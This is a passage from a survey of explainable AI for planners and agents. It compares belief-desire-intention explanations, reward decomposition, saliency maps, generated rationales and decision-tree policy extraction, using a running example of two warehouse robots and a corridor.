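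A newer model can also make errors. *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration* (Horn and Gnad, 2026) connected ChatGPT-5.4 to a tool that answers questions about all the plans for a task. Ten people completed all 12 of their exercises with the language model, compared with an average of 9.5 when they typed the tool's commands themselves. They also took about a third of the time with the model. But the model once reported a number that didn't match the tool's output. It also sometimes failed to pick the best option from a list of figures, and when a user switched to German, it confused no longer requiring an action with forbidding it. Users could recover from these errors by asking again if they noticed them.

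A good reason for this division of labour is that a conflict is much harder to check than a plan. Anyone can check a plan by following its steps, but a conflict means that no plan achieves all the goals. An exact solver establishes this by ruling out every possibility, whereas a language model's statement that two goals conflict would need a separate proof. Researchers have often justified the division by arguing that language models can't plan reliably, but that argument is out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234.

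The text of an explanation also needs checking. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) requires that text explaining a verification program's output mention no state that is absent from the output and cover enough of the essential content. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) describes a method for explaining mathematical formulas that tests each explanation against the formula and adds detail until the two agree. Fairly simple explanations were usually enough, although extracting a testable statement from the text introduced some variability.

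Explanations of goal conflicts should be easier to check than most explanations, because the formal answer is a list of goals. A program could compare the goals named in a reply with those in the list. If the reply recommends dropping some goals, the program could also check that they include at least one from every conflict. But these checks would accept a reply that recommended dropping both deadlines when dropping one would be enough.

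## How do agents with explicit beliefs and goals explain themselves?

A planner can answer a question by going back to its model and planning again. Many agents choose a plan from a library written by a programmer instead of searching for one. They choose according to the goals they are pursuing and a stored list of facts they treat as true. Such an agent can record the facts and goals behind each choice and look them up when someone asks. The best-known design of this kind is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which follows the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people form plans and act on them. Its "beliefs" are database entries that may be wrong.

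### From the reasoning cycle to a log

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the reasoning cycle as follows:

1. Sensors deliver new information about the environment.
2. A belief revision function adds it to the agent's beliefs and deals with any contradictions.
3. The agent generates desires, the states it could aim for, from its beliefs and current intentions.
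4. A filter keeps the desires that look achievable. These become intentions, which have to be consistent with one another, although desires need not be.
5. The agent carries out plans for its intentions.

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) write a plan as π = (τ, γ, β). The agent adopts the plan when an event matches the trigger τ and the agent's beliefs satisfy the context condition γ. The body β lists the steps, some of which may have plans of their own, so the plans form a hierarchy.

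Suppose robot 1's main goal is to reach the east end. It has two plans. One is to cross the corridor if it will be free within 5 minutes, and the other is to take the detour if the wait would be longer. Under the crossing plan, the robot waits until the corridor is free and then drives through. At minute 0, robot 1 believes that the corridor is occupied and will be free in 4 minutes, so it chooses the crossing plan and waits. The log stores these beliefs, the robot's goals and the chosen plan. A program can turn part of the log entry into a sentence: "I waited because I believed the corridor was occupied and I want to cross."

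### Which beliefs and goals to mention

Every belief and goal between an agent's main goal and its action contributed to the choice, so a complete explanation from a large program would be very long. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (Harbers, Broekens and colleagues) compares five rules for selecting a single element.

| Rule | What it selects | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
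| G+1 | The goal directly above the action | I want to cross the corridor. |
| G+2 | The goal two levels above | I want to reach the east end. |
| B+1 | The belief that allowed the action | The corridor is occupied. |
| B+2 | The belief that allowed the goal above | The corridor will be free within 5 minutes. |
| Gnext | The goal or action that comes next | I want to enter the corridor. |

They tested these rules in three studies of virtual characters for training. In the first, eight navy instructors explained the actions of characters fighting a fire aboard a ship. When the instructors used their own words, 62 of their 88 explanations contained one element and the rest contained two. When they chose from a list, they mostly picked goals. In the second study, 20 people unfamiliar with firefighting mostly picked beliefs. In the third, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations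 of a virtual cook's actions, giving higher ratings to the goal directly above the action than to the belief.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that experts consider the broader situation, while novices need beliefs because these are harder to guess. The choice of explanation also depended on the type of action. For actions in a fixed sequence, instructors and novices chose beliefs at similar rates, 28% and 34%. Novices chose beliefs most often, 97% of the time, for actions that the agent takes only under certain conditions, but the instructors judged no actions of this type. Robot 1's wait is such an action, so "The corridor is occupied" is probably the best single reason to give a newcomer.

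Harbers and colleagues recommend explaining an action by default with both the belief and the goal directly above it. They did not test this pair, because each explanation they offered contained only one element. The recommendation rests partly on the pancake study, where people who saw the cook's goal hierarchy often selected one belief and one goal.

Later evidence is less favourable to explanations that give only beliefs and desires. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine a phone assistant that buys them a bus ticket without asking. Participants ranked five explanations, and the one with only beliefs and desires ranked in the bottom group. They preferred explanations with a "valuing", a statement of what makes the chosen option good. In this case, the bus was quicker than walking, and the assistant believed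 speed mattered most to the user. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that an explanation was preferred by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires.

The valuing was also the only element that compared the bus with an alternative, so people may have liked the comparison. In the corridor, a valuing would be "Waiting gets me there a minute sooner than the detour, and time matters most." A standard BDI agent's plans have conditions but no record of how good each option is, so it can't give this explanation unless someone adds that information.

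Wang and colleagues surveyed 33 people about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected, such as driving to the dishwasher when asked to collect cups from a table. Participants rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the circumstances responsible for the action averaged 4.38. Long lists of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, long lists of its intentions 3.34, and the high-level goal alone 1.59. Fox and colleagues' objection to "Because it got me closer to the goal" as an explanation evidently applies to these users. All of these studies measured preferences, so they don't show whether the explanations helped anyone predict the agent's behavior.

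### When to explain

In the kitchen survey, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Wang and colleagues therefore give the robot a list of the actions that people expect to follow each action. If the next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. A program builds the explanation by collecting the conditions of the plans that led to the action, then adding the coming steps up to the first one that changes any of those conditions. For example, the kitchen robot would explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it.

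The list's weakness is that it records which action follows which, but not why. Once robot 1 has explained a wait at the corridor, "wait" is on the list, so the robot would not explain the next wait, even if robot 2 had broken down inside.

Sado and colleagues describe ARTUE, a goal-driven autonomy system whose planner predicts the states that a plan should produce. A controller compares these predictions with what the agent observes. If they differ, the controller looks for hidden facts that would explain the difference and sets a new goal. For example, if robot 1 finds the corridor still occupied at minute 4 and infers that robot 2 has stalled, it might adopt the goal of calling for help. The inference could be wrong, because the corridor would also be occupied if a third robot had entered as robot 2 left.

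The SAT (situation awareness-based agent transparency) display gives an operator information without waiting for a surprise or a question. Its first level shows the agent's goal, state and intended action. The second shows its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and the third shows the expected outcome, including the chance of failure. For robot 1, the three levels might read "Waiting to cross", "Corridor occupied" and "Arrival at minute 8 unless robot 2 stalls". The third level requires a prediction that an agent with ready-made plans may not need for its own decisions.

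### Several agents reporting at once

An operator in charge of ten robots could easily get more explanations than anyone can read. *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) tests ways of reducing the number of explanations in a simulation of delivery drones. Each drone is a BDI agent that compares its current beliefs B with its previous beliefs B_old to find everything it has started or stopped believing, ΔB = (B ∖ B_old) ∪ (B_old ∖ B). If the number of changes exceeds a set threshold, or if its intentions have changed enough, the drone sends an explanation. An assistant agent with an overview of all the drones can rewrite or drop explanations before they reach the operator.

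Ninety volunteers, in three groups of 30, watched the same videos. The first group saw explanations above a fixed priority, and the second had a filter that adapted to how busy the situation was. The third had the adaptive filter plus contrastive explanations of unexpected events, such as a drone heading for package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone had delivered package 1. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is better, and average counting errors.

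| | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation improved my understanding | 2.83 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| The busiest video had enough detail | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Ten drones were not too many to follow | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
| Error in counting 30 deliveries | 15.0 | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| Error in counting 12 problems | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The third group gave significantly higher ratings than the first on all six questions about understanding, detail and overload, and the second group did so on three. The second and third groups didn't differ significantly, so the study supports the combination but doesn't show that contrast helped by itself. Trust didn't differ significantly between any two groups.

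The study also can't show that short explanations are better than complete ones, because all three groups had a filter. In earlier experiments, Mualla and colleagues found that people preferred more detail until the amount overwhelmed them. The counting questions are useful because they don't rely on participants' opinions of their own understanding, but they test whether participants noticed events, not whether they knew why the events happened. Participants also couldn't intervene, so the results are weak evidence of how a working team would perform.

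Explaining each agent separately may also leave out how the agents' decisions are connected. KAGR, another system in Sado and colleagues' review, intercepts events while the agents are running and stores each agent's reasoning as ⟨K, A, G, R⟩, for knowledge, action, goal and relation. For robot 1, these could be "the corridor is occupied", "wait", "reach the east end" and "depends on robot 2 leaving". A program links the entries in a causal map and uses logical rules to turn the map into an explanation.

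### Questions that a log can't answer

If the operator asks "Why didn't you take the detour?", the log may contain nothing about the detour. BDI programs commonly check plans in order and adopt the first one whose condition holds, so robot 1 may never have tested the detour plan. It would then have to rerun its reasoning to answer.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that uses a robot's stored beliefs to explain its actions. All the robot's information passes through a Central Executive, which contains a BDI agent and a component called the Explainer. In the paper's example, a rover patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the Explainer looks up the stored belief that an obstacle was in the way.

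An inspector might instead ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The Explainer then sends the agent the instruction as a dry run. The agent tries to select the relevant plan without carrying it out, and reports which condition fails, in this case because X is too close to a storage drum. This requires changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, and Luckcuck and colleagues leave the implementation to future work.

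To answer a question about a past decision, the agent has to do the dry run with the beliefs it held at the time. If robot 1 restores its beliefs from minute 0 and tests the detour plan, the plan's condition fails because the expected wait was only 4 minutes. If the condition had held, robot 1 would have crossed only because the crossing plan came first in the library. If the operator asks why robot 1 didn't get robot 2 to reverse, the answer may be that nobody wrote a plan for that.

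A successful dry run shows that the agent would refuse one instruction, given its current beliefs. If the rover's map puts a drum in the wrong place, the agent may accept an instruction it should refuse. To check more than individual instructions, Luckcuck and colleagues recommend a model checker, a program that can prove an agent's decisions always follow a stated rule.

Debrief replays a decision with some circumstances changed, so it can explain the decision without a record of the agent's beliefs. Its agent is a simulated fighter pilot that has to justify its main decisions after a patrol mission. Harbers and colleagues object that Debrief infers what the agent must have believed without access to its actual beliefs. Suppose robot 1 had two sufficient reasons to wait, an occupied corridor and a dispatcher's order. The robot would still wait if either one were removed, so a program that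 removed one factor at a time would report that neither mattered. A log would show both beliefs but not that each was enough by itself, so the two methods are worth combining.

### A general algorithm with a hand-made vocabulary

Sado and colleagues label explainable BDI agents "transparent" and "domain-specific". "Domain-specific" describes the agent better than the explanation method, because Harbers and colleagues used the same selection rules for fighting a ship fire, fighting a house fire and making pancakes, in two programming languages. They wrote a new goal hierarchy for each task, but the agents needed one anyway.

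However, a hierarchy that produces good behaviour can still produce poor explanations. If "go to the shop" is the goal directly above "cycle to the shop", the G+1 rule explains the cycling by a wish to go to the shop. Harbers and colleagues recommend moving up one more level, to a goal such as buying ingredients. They also show that two hierarchies can generate identical behaviour but different explanations, because the names and levels of the goals determine the explanation but have little effect on behaviour.

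Calling an explanation "transparent" also guarantees less than it seems to. Harbers and colleagues suggest adding beliefs that the agent always holds to the conditions of its plans, solely to make explanations more informative. For example, Robot 1 could always believe that robots can't pass each other in the corridor, which would help an operator who thinks there are two lanes. But a programmer could also add "safety comes first" to every plan's conditions, and the robot would then give this as a reason for everything it did. The explanation would still come directly from the robot's beliefs. Replaying the decision without this belief wouldn't expose the problem, because the plan's condition would fail and the robot would do something else.

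A log also leaves out why a plan has its particular conditions. Čyras and colleagues point to criticism that symbolic systems still do too little to justify their individual reasoning steps. If a programmer made robot 1 give way because robot 2 usually carries urgent parcels, the program may contain only the rule "wait if the corridor is occupied", with no record of the reason for it.

### When a neural network supplies the beliefs

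The condition in a BDI plan is usually either true or false, while a neural network that processes camera images outputs a score. Suppose the network gives "occupied" a score of 0.55 because of a shadow, and the software turns any score above 0.5 into a belief. Robot 1 will then explain that it believed the corridor was occupied. This explanation accurately reports the robot's reasoning but omits the shadow, which the operator needs to know about.

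Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI agents or similar designs, and found very few that connect learned perception to an agent's beliefs. They consider turning perception into beliefs an open problem, partly because neural networks can be confident and wrong. They suggest giving beliefs probabilities, or using logics that tolerate contradictions. With probabilities, robot 1 could report that the corridor was "probably occupied", although an overconfident network would make this misleading too. Some of the agents in the review have no separate list of beliefs, because their knowledge is implicit in the parameters of a language model, so a program can't explain their actions by looking up beliefs in a log.

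Storing the sensor data with each belief would at least let people check the conversion from one to the other. Luckcuck and colleagues' Explainer stores both, so the rover could show an operator the image in which it detected an obstacle. An operator who saw robot 1's image would probably recognise the shadow, but would need a method for explaining the network to find out why it mistook the shadow for a robot.

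## Should a learned policy be explained afterwards or made readable?

In some robots, a neural network both interprets the camera images and chooses the actions. Such a robot has no plan library and no log of beliefs, so nobody can look up why it waited. Some researchers keep the network and either explain its behaviour from outside or change its training so that it produces numbers people can interpret. Others replace the network with something readable, such as a decision tree.

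### Describing when the robot acts

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed a method for answering questions such as "When do you wait?" It needs recordings of the controller but no access to its internal workings:

1. A program records the controller in real or simulated runs, and builds a graph of the states it visited and the actions it took.
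2. The program matches the question to a template, here "When do you [action]?", and collects the states in which the robot took that action.
3. It describes these states with predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that each come with a phrase in plain language.
4. It looks for a short logical formula that covers the collected states and leaves out the others.
5. It puts the phrases from the formula into a sentence.

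Suppose robot 1 has three predicates: it is at the corridor entrance (E), the corridor is occupied (O), and its battery is low (L). In the recordings, the robot waited when all three were true and when only E and O were true. The battery made no difference, so (E∧O∧L) ∨ (E∧O∧¬L) reduces to E∧O. The answer is "I wait when I am at the entrance and the corridor is occupied."

Hayes and Shah applied the method to hand-written rules, reinforcement learning with a table of values, and deep reinforcement learning. They report that it helped non-experts find faults. For example, an answer that ended "or when my gripper is empty" would immediately show the operator that something was wrong.

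A short formula can imply more than the recordings support. If robot 1 never reached an occupied corridor with a low battery while the program was recording, E∧O∧¬L would describe its waits exactly. E∧O is shorter, but it also covers the unobserved low-battery case, in which the network might send the robot away to charge.

The formula also describes when an action occurs, which isn't necessarily what causes it. Suppose a warning lamp lights up whenever the corridor is occupied, and the network reacts only to the lamp. The formula "the robot stays out of the corridor when it is occupied" will be correct as long as the lamp works. An operator who relies on that formula won't expect the robot to drive into an occupied corridor when the bulb fails.

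### Splitting the reward into types

Many reinforcement learning agents choose the action with the highest Q-value. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, but this single number doesn't show what is good or bad about each action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues have the agent learn a separate value Q_c for each type of reward c, so that Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a). A program can then compare two actions by reward type, using the differences Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

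Suppose robot 1 is deciding whether to wait or to drive into the corridor while robot 2 is inside. These are the differences between the values of waiting and driving in:

| Reward type | Waiting minus driving in |
|---|---|
| Time | −4 |
| Collision risk | +6 |
| Energy | +1 |
| Total | +3 |

With a dozen reward types, such a table would be hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than the sum of all the disadvantages. The program finds this set by adding advantages from largest to smallest until they outweigh the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 4 and the lower collision risk alone is worth 6, so the program can output "I waited because driving in risked a collision" and leave out the energy.

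If the collision risk were worth only +3 and the energy +2, neither alone would outweigh the 4 points for lost time, so the explanation would have to include both. To show why both are needed, a second part of the definition has the program remove the smallest advantage from the set, which leaves 3, and find the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than 3. The lost time is enough by itself, since it counts for 4.

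The label "post-hoc" also fits this method poorly because the method changes the agent's training, so nobody can add it to a finished agent that has learned only total values.

How the agent learns these values determines whether they describe its actual future. An earlier algorithm, HRA, updates the value for each reward type as if the agent would then maximise that type alone. When Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, the agent reached the cell directly below a treasure and then repeatedly drove into a wall. Its separate values showed that it expected an additional reward for gold after every action except taking the treasure, which would have ended the game. It never went to collect that gold, so the values correctly explained its decision but wrongly predicted what would happen next.

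Their own algorithm first finds the action with the highest total value, then updates the value for each type on the assumption that the agent will take that action. They proved that the separate values converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but a simple network also came very close to the correct values in the grid world.

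The method was also useful for debugging a simulated lunar lander. Near the landing pad, the minimal explanations included the lander's speed and its distance from the pad, while the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. Speed and distance were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. A developer would want to know this, because an agent that mostly pursues shaping rewards may not do what the designers wanted. The researchers did these case studies themselves, with no outside users.

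### Do the separate values help people?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars, which show the separate values as a bar chart, on 124 people without a background in AI. Participants watched an agent make 14 decisions about what to attack in a simple strategy game. One group saw reward bars after each decision, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected each value. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

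Only the group that saw both types of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The reward bars did help people notice that the agent's values included large penalties for attacking its own side, which it never seemed to do if it had an alternative. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars.

The penalties were left over from training. The agent had learned the values of a policy that sometimes acted at random to explore and occasionally hit friendly targets. It stopped exploring after training, but the values still included those accidents. As with HRA, the bars accurately showed the values behind the choice, but those values no longer matched what would happen under the policy the agent now followed.

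Understanding the agent better didn't reliably help people predict it. Participants predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At three of those decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Several said they had tried to take everything into account. More practice might have helped, since participants also had to learn the game and had only eight minutes for each decision after the first.

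### Testing what a saliency map suggests

Reward bars show that collision risk was worth 6 points, but a neural network still computes that number. Researchers often use saliency maps to examine such a network. In one common method, a program blurs a small part of the input image, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the image to produce a heat map.

If the map of robot 1's camera image is brightest over robot 2, it shows only that the network's output is sensitive to those pixels. An engineer can't conclude from this that robot 1 has learned to give way to oncoming robots, because the map could look the same if the network had learned to stop for anything red.

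Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They recommend turning each claim into a testable hypothesis, then changing the game and checking whether the map changes as predicted. Changing the game is better than blurring pixels because blurring produces images that the game could never show, and the network's response to such images may mean little.

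They tested three hypotheses on two Atari games:

- **Aiming at tunnels.** In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and can open a tunnel through the wall to reach the top layers. The map was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the brightness didn't stay the same, even after they moved the ball and paddle too.
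- **Using the score.** In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, by differing amounts, but the maps hardly changed.
- **Watching nearby enemies.** Enemies in Amidar seemed to be brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements showed no substantial relationship, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness.

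The Breakout result doesn't prove that the agent ignored tunnels, because it might have learned to aim only at tunnels in certain places. The score experiment is more informative because it also measured how well the agent played. The map correctly identified the score as an input that mattered, since altering it harmed the agent's performance. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score or which alterations would do the most harm.

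Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without other evidence. They trained their agents with a single algorithm, so agents trained with other algorithms might produce more consistent maps. Six years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described saliency maps as mainly an exploratory tool in this field, and proposed using them more systematically to study patterns in what agents attend to.

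The maps don't clearly help users either. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves as well from plain screenshots as from maps of the objects that influenced it. The engineer would learn more by parking a trolley where robot 2 had been in the corridor and seeing whether robot 1 still waits.

### Reasons borrowed from people

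A sentence is easier to understand than a heat map or bar chart, which readers have to interpret. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network to produce the kind of reason a person would give for an action. This is the system from Sado and colleagues' review that explains moves in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping between logs.

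Sixty people played the game while explaining their moves aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after every move, a program transcribed what the player said, and players could correct the text. This produced more than 2,000 examples, each containing a game state, a move and the player's reason for it. The researchers used these to train a translation network to turn states and moves into sentences. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes an earlier phase of this work, which relied partly on sentences generated from a grammar.

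In the first study, 128 people watched videos of five moves and rated three reasons for each. They rated the generated reasons well above reasons picked at random from the players' commentary, but below the best human ones. They rated, among other things, whether each reason helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. But the moves came from human players, so the study could measure only how plausible the reasons were, not how faithfully they described an agent's reasoning.

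The second study shows how an explanation's plausibility can differ from its fidelity. Ehsan and colleagues had trained two versions of the network, one given only a 7×7 window around the frog and the other given the whole board. The smaller window was also enough for a learning agent to play well. When 65 people compared the two versions, 48 said the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the other. People also preferred the whole-board version for explaining failures and unexpected actions, because its reasons seemed more detailed and far-sighted.

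If the agent saw only the window, though, these preferred reasons could mention logs it had no information about. Similarly, robot 1 might see only the corridor in front of it, while a sentence generator with access to the warehouse's delivery records explains that the robot is waiting to let an urgent parcel through. The operator would like this explanation and might then expect robot 1 to go first when it carries the urgent parcel itself, but nothing in its network would make it do so.

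Ehsan and colleagues define a rationale as a justification based on how a human would think, and acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily reveal the agent's true decision process. They recommend other techniques for people who need a more technical explanation. Rationales may be good enough for a game character, where a false reason does little harm, but an operator who has to decide whether a robot is safe needs an explanation that reflects how the robot actually makes decisions.

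### Replacing the network with a tree

Anyone can trace a single decision through the yes-or-no tests of a decision tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that existing methods for training a tree directly by reinforcement learning failed even on simple problems. Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a neural network first and then has a tree imitate it:

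1. Run the network and record the states it reaches and the actions it chooses.
2. Sample from these records, favouring states where a bad action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Let the tree control the system, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
5. Add these records to the data and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the best tree.

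The fourth step matters because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and these lead to states that the network would never reach. If VIPER trained the tree only on the network's runs, the tree would have no examples of how to recover.

In the second step, VIPER gives each state the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of following the network's policy and minₐ Q(s, a) is the value of the worst available action. Suppose robot 1 would lose 100 points by driving into an occupied corridor, but only 1 point by taking the worst action on an open floor. VIPER then samples the corridor state 100 times as often, because a small tree can't copy the network's policy in every state and should prioritize the corridor.

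Bastani and colleagues give an example of why counting how often two policies agree isn't enough. An agent moves along a line of states, and the best policy is to go left almost everywhere but turn off just before the end to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in nearly every state, but it misses the turn and gets no reward. Always going right leads to another reward that is almost as large, even though it disagrees with the best policy nearly everywhere.

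The table shows how the trees performed compared with the networks they imitated.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| A simplified version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the maximum possible, and the half-cheetah tree lost about 4%. The weighting made the trees much smaller. In Atari Pong, DAGGER, an earlier imitation algorithm without the weighting, needed 7,967 nodes to reach the maximum reward.

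The tree for the cart has just one test, so anybody can understand it. Very few people could describe the general behaviour of a tree with 769 nodes, although each decision follows a short path. The half-cheetah tree is more than ten times larger and is hardly readable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't balance size and performance optimally, so smaller trees may sometimes work as well.

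The tree's tests also have to use features that people understand. The Pong tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, while the network it imitated received images. A tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels would be no easier to understand than a network. Saulières describes several later methods that address this, including one that finds the characters and objects in a game's image and gives their coordinates to the tree. In a warehouse, something, probably another neural network, would still have to turn camera images into "the corridor is occupied". The tree would make the decision to wait readable, but the decision could still be wrong if a shadow made the corridor look occupied.

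Other successors change the form of the tree. Some test a weighted sum of several inputs at each node, which makes the tree smaller but each test harder to read. One version needed only 1.1% as many parameters as the original network, but parameter counts are a poor guide to readability. An operator could follow ten tests like "Is the corridor occupied?" more easily than three that each add up a dozen weighted sensor readings. A 2024 method converts one of these weighted-sum trees into a Python program.

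*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that training a tree to imitate a neural network produces a poor policy when the tree can't approximate the network well. It proposes learning a tree policy from the start, using methods designed for neural networks. The agent then looks for the best behaviour a tree can express, which may differ from anything the network would do.

### Trees for a team

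Imitating each agent separately can spoil a team's coordination. Suppose both robots' networks have learned that robot 2 goes first, and each robot gets its own tree. To keep the trees small, the algorithm might simplify both to "enter if the corridor is free". Each tree would choose the same action as its network most of the time, but when the robots arrived together at an empty corridor, both would drive in.

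*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to such cases by training the agents' trees jointly. The training can then account for how the other trees will behave, which may differ from how the networks behaved. In the corridor, it could add a test to keep robot 1 back. Joint training requires access to the whole team's policies at once, which might not be available in a warehouse with robots from two manufacturers.

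MAVIPER is the only multi-agent method among the tree surrogates in Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024. Even if every tree is readable, people still have to work out what the agents will do together. Methods that summarise a team's behaviour address this problem.

### The case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for readable models in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a simple explanation of a complicated model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would do everything the original does, and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users won't know which ones. If a tenth are wrong, people can't rely on any particular explanation.

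Rudin also disputes the common assumption that readable models are less accurate. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful variables, careful work usually produces a readable model that performs about as well. One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and criminal record to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

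Her first argument works well against surrogates that imitate an entire model, but less well against explanations that answer a single question. Suppose an engineer re-runs robot 1's network with robot 2 removed from the scene, and the robot drives on. The explanation "It would have gone if the corridor had been empty" is then exactly right about that situation, even though it doesn't copy the whole network. Reward bars also show the agent's own values, not approximations of them. Both kinds of explanation can be accurate and still mislead people by leaving things out.

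Her second argument is harder to assess for agents that learn by trial and error, because her evidence comes mainly from predictions made from tables of data. VIPER's results support it for balancing a pole and playing Pong from a list of positions, but less so for the half-cheetah, where the tree was enormous and slightly worse. Lipton's defence of post-hoc explanation also applies here, because if the opaque model really is better, giving it up makes the agent perform worse. That may be acceptable for a robot that loses 4% of its speed in exchange for a policy that people can check, but it probably isn't for one that has to recognise pedestrians from camera images, because nobody knows how to write that skill as a short list of tests.

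VIPER also suggests that the choice is less stark, because an opaque model can help produce a readable one. Bastani and colleagues build on earlier research suggesting that neural networks do better mainly because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent good solutions. If that's right, developers can use a network to teach a decision tree and then discard the network, since the tree doesn't need it to act.

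### One tree, two uses

What an extracted tree explains depends on whether it replaces the network. Suppose an engineer has extracted a tree from robot 1's network, and the tree's path for the current state reads "at the entrance, corridor occupied: wait". The explanation is transparent if the tree controls the robot, because these tests are then the reason it stopped. If the network still controls the robot, the path is a post-hoc guess at why the network output "wait".

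| | The tree controls the robot | The network controls the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The path for this decision | Shows the tests that produced the action | Shows tests that would have produced the same action |
| A state where tree and network disagree | No effect on the explanation | The explanation is wrong |
| A fault in the tree | The robot has the fault | The robot may not have it |
| A proof that the tree never enters an occupied corridor | Covers the robot's decisions | Doesn't cover them |
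| Performance lost by simplifying | The robot performs worse | None |

Bastani and colleagues' tree for a simplified version of Pong got the maximum reward in 50 test games. They then used a program that checks logical formulas to search for a starting position from which the tree could lose, and found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't have this fault.

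The tree would have been a misleading explanation of the network, because an engineer reading it would have looked for a fault the network didn't have. The fault was real when the tree itself was the controller, but the researchers could see which part of the tree caused it. They added one test at the top of the tree, ran the check again and proved that the new version never loses, all in a few seconds. They couldn't say whether the network had faults of its own. Their proof relied on an exact description of how the ball and paddle move, which a warehouse wouldn't have for its robots and the people walking among them.

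Saulières classifies VIPER as a surrogate method because its decision tree imitates an opaque policy. But Bastani and colleagues wanted the tree to control the system so that they could verify its behaviour. Whether a tree is a surrogate therefore depends on how it is used rather than how it was learned. An imitation becomes a transparent policy once it controls the system, and a tree learned from scratch would be only a surrogate if someone used it to explain a different agent.

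The two uses also call for different training. A tree that will control the robot should earn as much reward as possible, even if it then acts differently from the network. A surrogate should agree with the network, including in states where little is at stake, because people may ask about those too. VIPER's weighting is designed for the first use. A tree that gets every dangerous situation right but often takes a different route from the network across an open floor would control the robot very well, but people couldn't rely on it to predict which way the network will turn.

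Users of a surrogate can catch some of its errors. Suppose robot 1's tree agrees with its network in 98% of decisions, and the robot makes 1,000 decisions a day. About 20 explanations a day would then be for an action the robot didn't take. A program can detect these by comparing the tree's action with the network's, and can tell the operator that it has no explanation. But operators may need an explanation most in these cases, because the decisions that a simple tree gets wrong are probably often the ones that surprise people.

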